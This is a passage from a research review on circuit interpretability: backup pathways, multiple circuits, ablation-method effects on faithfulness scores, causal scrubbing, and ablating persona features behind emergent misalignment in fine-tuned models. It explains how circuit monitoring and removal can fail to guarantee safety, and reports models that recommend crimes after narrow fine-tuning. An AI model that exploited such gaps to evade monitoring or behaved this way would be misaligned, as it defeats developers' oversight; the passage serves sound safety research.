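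A pathway that becomes active only under ablation is no threat in a model that runs unedited, so a developer who only monitors a circuit can ignore that pathway. But if the developer's system suppresses the circuit whenever the monitor detects activity, that suppression is an ablation, and the developer has to test the model with the circuit suppressed.

It is also hard to show that a pathway becomes active only under ablation. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, even with nothing removed. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues measured cover signal strengths that occur naturally, so a prompt that weakens the main signal could produce some of the same compensation as an ablation. To dismiss a backup as harmless in the unedited model, a developer would need evidence that no prompt the guarantee covers can activate it.

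## Can one model hold several circuits for the same behaviour?

Researchers find backup heads by first removing part of the model. A model might also hold several circuits that can each produce the same behaviour while the model is intact. Joshi and colleagues warned that finding one circuit does not show that it is the only one, and several recent experiments have looked for others.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

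In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed the possible circuits in networks with only a few neurons. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (one input or the other, but not both). When they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 gave the right answer every time. They also worked out which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted a circuit's activations.

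Two circuits that differ by one connection count as two, and all 85 of these circuits end at the same output neuron, so they are not 85 separate pathways. The count doesn't show how many connections someone would have to cut to block them all.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the toy result may overstate the problem for them. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale should show that it does.

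They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough to predict or steer a network, but not to rule out a behaviour.

### Two circuits with little overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who classified AND and OR gates.) They used a strict sufficiency test, in which every connection outside the circuit contributes zero, and they call a circuit that can do the task under this test a sheaf. Wang and colleagues had used a less strict test, with averages instead of zeros and the MLP layers left running.

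Their search gives each connection e a number l_e, and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent. The function σ turns l_e into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the connection. After finding one circuit, R, they search again with a penalty for reusing its connections:

loss = fidelity + λ_s × sparsity + λ_c × completeness + λ_o × overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(l_e) over every connection e in R)

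|E| is the number of connections in the model, and each λ is the weight of one term. The fidelity term favours circuits that do the task, the sparsity term favours small circuits, and the completeness term favours circuits whose removal ruins the model's performance on the task.

On indirect object identification, this method produced two circuits that both chose the right name every time:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
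|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means preferring the right name to the other name in the prompt, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Without the penalty, Chen, Jin and colleagues found two circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On eight other tasks, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 per cent, and every circuit scored above 91 per cent.

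They describe these overlaps as close to chance, but A and B share twice as many connections as two random circuits of the same sizes would. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections in this graph, so the random circuits would share about 46. A and B also connect many of the same components in different ways. Their overlap is 64 per cent when measured by components, so removing whole heads or MLP layers from one circuit would often damage the other.

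Chen, Jin and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core, but the 11 shared connections look more like evidence for a small one. The number of connections common to every circuit can only stay the same or fall as more circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none in common.

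Some of the variety also comes from using an undemanding test. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Does the intact model use both circuits?

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". If so, A and B would be parallel pathways, and B should still do the task without A. But accuracy falls to 46 per cent when A is removed, even though 93 per cent of B's connections remain. Either B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In both cases, B would not preserve the behaviour after a developer removed A.

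Alternatively, the search may assemble circuits that the model does not use. It can choose among 32,500 connections and keeps adjusting its choice until the circuit performs the task, which is much like training a small network out of GPT-2's parts. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights could test this. If that also produced an accurate circuit, a circuit's success in isolation would be poor evidence that the original model uses it.

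### A circuit of three connections

The 11 common connections are enough to score over 90 per cent. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched among them for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found one with three connections and an accuracy of 86.7 per cent. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and then to the output.

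This circuit gives good reason to doubt that a circuit's success in isolation shows how the intact model works. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The three-connection circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The intact model relies mainly on its name movers.

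Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed the three connections from the full model, leaving everything else running:

| Connections removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They emphasise that no single connection is indispensable, so anyone who tested one connection at a time would have dismissed all three. The result for two connections is more useful to a developer. Cutting two of the 32,500 connections lowered accuracy to 31 per cent, which means the model then preferred the wrong name on most of these prompts.

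The three connections form a chain. If they mattered only as parts of that chain, cutting one would do as much damage as cutting all three, so at least some of them must also matter for other reasons.

When the search had to avoid all three connections, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 per cent. It did find accurate circuits after Chen, Jin and colleagues split the prompts into those whose answer is the first name and those whose answer is the second. They infer that the three connections seem essential only when the two kinds of prompt are combined. But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, because a circuit can score 100 per cent on the first group by always outputting the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice.

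### What the theorem assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem that faithful circuits with little overlap exist. It rests on four assumptions:

- Each connection adds its own contribution to the residual stream, with no LayerNorm.
- The contributions have a nearly linear effect on the output, so they can simply be summed.
- The model's top answer leads by a margin of at least γ, and a circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, where δ is less than γ/2.
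- There are two sets of connections with little overlap whose summed contributions differ by no more than δ.

Making the last two assumptions amounts to assuming most of the conclusion. The linear assumption is also doubtful, because it is most plausible for small changes to a network, and these circuits leave out 96 per cent of the connections.

A counting argument is meant to support the fourth assumption. A model has so many possible circuits that, if each must produce one of a limited number of results, two must produce nearly the same result. The proof counts each head and each MLP layer as one connection, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections and at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. Each score on which two circuits must agree at least doubles the number of possible results, so the argument stops guaranteeing a match at about 150 scores, or 75 prompts with two names each.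 Even a guaranteed match would show only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could disagree with the model.

The theorem therefore adds little to the experiments. It gives a developer no way to count the pathways in a real model.

### Separate sets of neurons that change an answer

Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers can understand most individual neurons directly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives the figures for one of Goodfire's demonstrations, in which Qwen3 32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

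The random neurons are a sensible control and show that the choice of group matters, but they leave open whether all 18 neurons are needed and whether a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz investigated both questions with groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, but did not test Goodfire's neurons.

The questions all had two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the run on the full question. This usually made the model prefer "Simba", while patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one:

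| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that was enough | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two such subsets that shared no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The separate subsets can help or hinder a developer, depending on which answer the developer wants to prevent. If "Scar" is the unsafe answer, the developer can prevent it by patching either subset. If "Simba" is the unsafe answer, either subset can be used to trigger it, and holding one fixed might not stop the other from triggering it.

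The subsets also look more like shares of one total than separate circuits. Adding up the effects of single neurons accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. When the original answer leads only slightly, many small groups of neurons can change which answer leads. Yavuz found separate subsets on 13 of the 15 questions where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but on only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the two answers' logits, without checking what the model would write.

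Testing every subset of 12 neurons is thorough only for those 12. Yavuz selected them mainly for their individual effects, which could exclude neurons that matter only in combination. Each group also had little effect on questions other than its own, with a median effect of 0.09 to 0.18 times the original answer's lead, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 times on its own question. Blocking one answer this way would therefore do little to block similar answers to other questions.

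### Redundancy in pairs and triples

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* reports that redundancy grew as more features were removed together. The model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The measure was:

ratio = (effect of removing features together) / (sum of the effects of removing each alone)

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples of features from the same biological pathway. If each feature alone had an effect of 1, two would have a joint effect of 1.48 and three a joint effect of 1.77. Much of the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 would occur even if the third feature added as much as the second did (0.48), because the ratio for triples would then be 1.96/3, or 0.65.

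A ratio below 1 fits features that work in sequence, where losing one already makes the other useless. If one feature were a backup for the other, removing both would do far more damage than the two separate removals added together, so the ratio would be well above 1. Only 7 of 5,000 measurements on triples showed a joint effect clearly greater than the sum of the separate effects. This is some evidence against backups among the tested features, but the study measured effects on features in a later layer, not on the model's output.

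### One mechanism found many times

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for circuits that look different from each other. Jingcheng Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The team used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set sampled by frequency. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

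The circuits for different bands differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. Connections found in only one band also improved copying in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests also showed that internal activations were interchangeable between bands.

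Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a circuit search finds one of many equivalent descriptions of the same computation. When the model can do without any one of several connections, the search has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the input can determine which it keeps.

Sufficiency results also depend on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even if the search selected only one. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore look sufficient because the test includes connections that are not part of it.

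Their tests can detect a difference between circuits when there is one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when it contained one cue, and to answer from memory when it contained another. In the six models where direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, the same methods found circuits that differed in both structure and function. These models have something close to a conditional pathway, and the methods could detect it because the prompts included both cues. The tests on the Pythia models varied only how common the tokens were, so they can't rule out a pathway that responds to something else. They also didn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

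Two circuits with little overlap therefore have at least three possible explanations, and each calls for different work from a developer:

| Explanation | After removing one circuit | How to rule out the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit is a separate pathway | The behaviour remains | Remove part of every pathway, including any not yet found |
| Both are descriptions of one mechanism | The behaviour disappears if the circuit includes an essential part | Find and remove the essential parts |
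| The search assembled circuits that the model does not use | The result is hard to predict | Start again from experiments on the intact model |

The results from GPT-2 small fit the second or third explanation better than the first, because removing either of two accurate circuits ruined the model's performance on the task. If the second is right, finding another circuit is not by itself evidence of another pathway, and a developer can focus on what the circuits share. But a shared core that can do the task may not be a blocking set, so the developer would still have to test removing it.

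### Consistency and specificity

Whether circuits share a core also depends on the size of their parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. They tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing a circuit harms its own task more than others (specificity).

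They found a circuit for each example separately, then collected the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples for a task. One of their two search methods gave these results:

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit made up of recurring parts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

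Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific to one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Of these, 14 were MLP layers, which probably do general work that most tasks need. Removing such a circuit might well disable every pathway to an unsafe behaviour, including unknown ones, but it would also damage much of what the model does safely. A good necessity score would then be weak evidence that the circuit is specific to that behaviour.

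Circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent. Removing the few recurring neurons considerably damaged performance on most tasks, though it left accuracy on indirect object identification unchanged. About 96 per cent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit were not among the recurring ones. A developer who removed only the recurring neurons would therefore leave most of such a circuit in place, and some of the remaining neurons might be enough to produce the behaviour on particular prompts.

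The search method also made a large difference. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56. Failing to find a second circuit with one method is therefore weak evidence that none exists. This applies to Punzo and colleagues' search for a backup animacy circuit, which used only one method.

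## How much does the result depend on the way a component is removed?

Different ablation methods can give the same circuit very different scores. A component's output can be replaced with zeros, an average or values from other prompts. Each replacement removes different information, and some disturb the rest of the network more than others. Different search methods also find different circuits.

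### Four ways to ablate a component

Suppose a head outputs 6 when the next word should be "Mary" and 4 when it should be "John". Later layers use the average, 5, to predict that a name comes next, and they use the difference from 5 to predict which name. The table shows what each method does on a "Mary" prompt.

| Method | Value inserted | What it removes | What it leaves | How it can disturb the network |
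|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | All the head's information | Nothing | The head may never output 0 in normal use |
| Mean ablation | 5 | Which name | That a name belongs here | No single prompt produces the average |
| Resample ablation | 4 or 6, from a random prompt | Which name | That a name belongs here | The value may contradict other components |
| Patching from a matched prompt | 4, from the same sentence with "John" as the answer | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | The value may contradict other components, but on fewer points |

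Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that removing a component can damage a network's performance. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the value inserted in the component's place, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put the network into a state that never arose in training.

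To isolate deletion, they search for the constant value that changes the model's predictions least. Let g(a) be the average change in the predictions when a component always outputs a. If a method inserts values without regard to the prompt, its damage is the average of g(a) over those values, which can't be lower than the minimum:

average of g(a) ≥ minimum of g(a)

The best constant, the one that does the least damage, contains no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from other methods that remove this information must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that these methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from the inserted value. The best constant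 did 89 per cent as much damage as patching from a prompt with different names, but patching requires a suitable matched prompt and can leave useful information behind.

In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022), researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argue for resampling because it preserves the normal variation in a component's output. They imagine a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 does little harm because M3 takes over. Resampling M2 does much more harm because the model keeps relying on M2's output, which is now wrong. They prefer the second result because M2 did matter in the intact model. But a developer who plans to delete M2 needs the first result, which shows that the behaviour will survive.

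### How far the scores moved

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect object circuit, whose original score was 87 per cent. The circuit stayed the same, but its score changed with the test:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially.
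- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads.
- Ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit lowered the score.
- Calculating the averages from more prompts raised it.

Some combinations scored above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others scored below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with connections at specified positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

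The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.5/2.25, or 67 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

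Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection supplies only each token's position. Zeroing this connection breaks the calculation, but resampling it changes nothing because positions are the same for every input. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task, so they concluded that the ablation method partly defines the task.

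If every prompt in a test of unsafe behaviour is a harmful request, a component that signals that a request is harmful may have nearly the same activation on all of them. Replacing that activation with one resampled from those prompts, or with the average over them, would leave the signal in place.

### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

Yavuz found a real example of such a signal in Qwen3 0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing A or B. Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly for their effect when zeroed, then measured how much different replacements reduced the answer margin (the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's).

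| Replacement | Fall in the answer margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Zero, applied to 12 random neurons instead | 0% |

The selected neurons' activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular question.

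The random-neuron control couldn't reveal this because it varied which neurons were zeroed but always used zero as the replacement value. Zeroing these 12 neurons did more damage than zeroing 12 others, which is unsurprising given how Yavuz had selected them. The control couldn't show whether the damage came from losing information about the question or from losing a constant. To find out, Yavuz had to keep the same neurons and change the replacement value.

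Two other common checks did not reveal the problem. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. A developer who deleted these neurons would see a real effect, but would be wrong to think that the neurons store the answers.

The neurons in Yavuz's *Lion King* experiment were more specific, but values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the margin by about 90% of its original size. That was roughly half the drop caused by values from the matching first step, so perhaps half of the original effect was general disruption.

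### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which checks what each component is supposed to compute as well as which components matter. Suppose that a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher's hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results, while C is irrelevant. The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

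- The researcher can replace A's activation with its value on any input that should give A the same result. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable.
- The researcher can replace anything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, such as C's activation or the effect of the third number on A, with its value on a random input.

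Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making as many replacements as the hypothesis allows in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Unlike an ordinary sufficiency test, this method tests claims about what the components inside the circuit compute.

The Redwood researchers tested their own explanation of a small model that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Their full explanation recovered 72 per cent of the model's performance, and less detailed versions recovered 84 and 88 per cent. For induction heads in a two-layer model, their first explanation recovered only 35 per cent. They raised this to 86 per cent by allowing information to flow along more paths.

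A false hypothesis can still pass if it leaves out both a useful component and components that oppose the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because the effects of the omissions can cancel out. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in its data. If every harmful prompt is also rude, a harm detector and a rudeness detector would get the same score.

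Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later suggested that this was partly because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thought they looked bad because they were unimpressive. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models had held up well under the test. The team that published the method abandoned interpretability research a few months later.

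### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers returned to this standard in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The smaller circuits passed both the sufficiency and necessity tests.

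Gao and colleagues write that drawing safety guarantees from interpretability requires a procedure for validating that explanations are faithful. They also say that their own circuits fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing. Activations that should have been interchangeable were interchangeable only for some tasks. They had also replaced the values of components outside the circuit with averages. In early experiments, it was much harder to find circuits that still worked when the replacements were random values from the training data.

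They nevertheless defend mean ablation. It can give components outside the circuit unnatural values, but this matters only if the circuit depends on those values, and they expect this to harm performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation might also remove variation that the model needs, but they think their necessity tests make this less of a concern. They also found that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than patching between matched prompts. For example, in one task the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching does not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

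The claim that unnatural states usually do harm is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. It is weaker for a circuit found by search, because the search can select the rare cases in which those states help. In a 2026 replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme demonstrated the problem by searching for a circuit that did a nonsense task, following sentences about girls with "when" and sentences about boys with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

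The replication also included a simplified indirect object task, in which every prompt used to find circuits had two people of opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time on those prompts. The circuits had probably learned to choose the gender opposite to the second person's, which works only when the genders differ.

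These experiments used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, though the researcher later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports instead that zero ablation required more components. Because the replication used zero ablation, it is stronger evidence against trusting a search that optimises a sufficiency score than against mean ablation.

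Gao and colleagues have better evidence for one of their explanations. Their circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unlike the two standard tests, this experiment used the intact model and inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit.

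### Which errors matter for safety?

An ablation can do general damage or leave information behind, and each error affects the two tests in opposite ways:

| | Necessity score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation does general damage | Too high | Usually too low |
| Ablation leaves information behind | Too low | Too high |

Scores that are too high are more dangerous than scores that are too low. If an unsafe behaviour disappears because removing a circuit damaged the network generally, a developer may conclude that the circuit was the source of the behaviour. The behaviour could then return if the developer switched to a less damaging edit or fine-tuned the model to repair the damage. If the rest of the network still supplies information during a sufficiency test, a developer may monitor only the circuit and miss the components that supply that information. Scores that are too low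 are more likely to waste time, although a low necessity score could also lead a developer to ignore a component that matters.

No single ablation method is cautious for both tests. Optimal ablation suits the necessity test because, of all the replacements that ignore the prompt, it uses the one that makes removing the component matter least. But in a sufficiency test, it chooses replacement values for the rest of the network that help the circuit. Li and Janson found that circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task had 88 per cent less error with optimal ablation than with resampling. They regard this as a more accurate measure of the circuit, but a developer deciding what to leave unmonitored should want a harsher test.

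### What researchers should report

For any test, researchers should report the replacement values and their source, whether they ablated components or connections, at which token positions, and how they averaged the scores. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Several controls can show whether general damage has inflated a necessity score. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

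necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the full model)

One study repeated its experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zero ablation. Researchers should remove circuits for other tasks and measure the damage to unrelated abilities. In one of Li and Subramani's tests, removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on other tasks. Comparing the two is much better evidence of a specific effect than measuring addition alone. As Yavuz recommends, researchers should also replace the components' values with those the same components produce on other prompts. If a developer plans to deploy an edited model, at least one necessity test should use exactly that edit.

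When testing sufficiency, researchers should take replacement values from a wide range of prompts, including harmless ones, so that the rest of the network doesn't still carry information that a request is harmful. They should also run the same circuit search on a nonsense task, and test the circuit on prompts that differ from those used to find it. One proposal, from a reply to the weight-sparse replication, is to let an adversary choose which components outside the circuit to ablate to make the circuit perform as badly as possible. Formal methods can go further and check a continuous range of replacement values, but an adversary is easier to add to an existing experiment, and reporting the worst result it finds would make a high sufficiency score harder to obtain by luck.

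## What happened when unsafe behaviours were ablated?

Researchers have removed or suppressed parts of models that seem to cause harmful advice, toxic text and other unsafe behaviour. This usually reduces the behaviour without eliminating it. The remaining behaviour may come from a second pathway that doesn't need the removed components, in which case a developer has to find that pathway. Or the removal may have been incomplete, in which case a more thorough edit of the same components might be enough.

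To tell which it is, researchers can check whether the original components are still active when the behaviour occurs. If not, they can look for other components whose removal reduces the remaining behaviour.

Many of these experiments target a direction, which is a pattern across the numbers in a layer's activation. Researchers can remove a direction on its own, so it is a component in the same sense as a head or a neuron. If h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the two usual operations are:

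ablation: h ← h − (h · v)v

steering: h ← h + αv

Ablation removes the part of h along v. Steering pushes h towards v if α is positive and away from v if α is negative. Steering away can push the component along v past zero, so it isn't always the same as ablation.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong medical advice may recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions.

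In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards these features made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced the misalignment. The strongest feature, which they called the toxic persona, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

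Different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature could therefore miss the factual errors.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for attention heads instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on three kinds of bad advice and chose the five heads in each model that contributed most to its misalignment direction. They then replaced those heads' outputs with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, from 16 answers to each of nine prompts.

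| Training data | No replacement | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. Between a quarter and three-fifths of the misalignment remained. This is weak evidence of a second pathway, because fine-tuning had also changed the MLP layers and the other 571 heads, and Haseeb and Tahir had ranked heads by their individual effects. They did not look for another pathway, and they say their result doesn't establish that the circuit is complete.

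### Does one direction work for every model?

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets have very similar misalignment directions. If so, a developer could find the direction once and remove it everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the similarity depends on the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

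Li and colleagues then ablated each direction in the model trained on medical advice:

| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing a direction found in a different fine-tuned model more than tripled the misalignment. That direction may have been suppressing the behaviour in this model, as the negative name movers suppress names in GPT-2 small. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a direction found in one fine-tuned model will make another one safer. The results don't show two pathways in one model, because each dataset produced a separate model.

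Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A test that uses only distant prompts would therefore have little misbehaviour to remove.

The effect also depends on the timing and type of intervention. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ablated a misaligned Qwen2.5 model's own misalignment direction and reduced misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. But when they steered a model away from the direction during fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Steering along random directions did not cause this rise.

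### Removing a subspace before and after the damage

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared removing a subspace (a group of directions) during training with removing it afterwards. To find the subspace, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B, before any harmful fine-tuning, on identical text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed.

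Ablating the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero on all 83 test prompts, while ablating a random subspace left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Nadaf therefore calls the subspace necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment.

But ablating the same subspace after fine-tuning removed only about 36 per cent of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17 to 52 per cent). The model needed the subspace to become misaligned, but most of the misalignment could persist without it. Similarly, the lever-pressing rats needed their motor cortex to learn the skill but not to perform it later.

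Nadaf says that the remaining 64 per cent could reflect other routes or a weaker operation. Both explanations are plausible. The ablation acted at only three of the model's 48 layers, so the layers in between could have restored some of the signal. Ablating the subspace at every layer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The zero also needs some caution, because the ablation may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all. The model was supposed to learn to give bad advice in one area without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but its score for giving that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.

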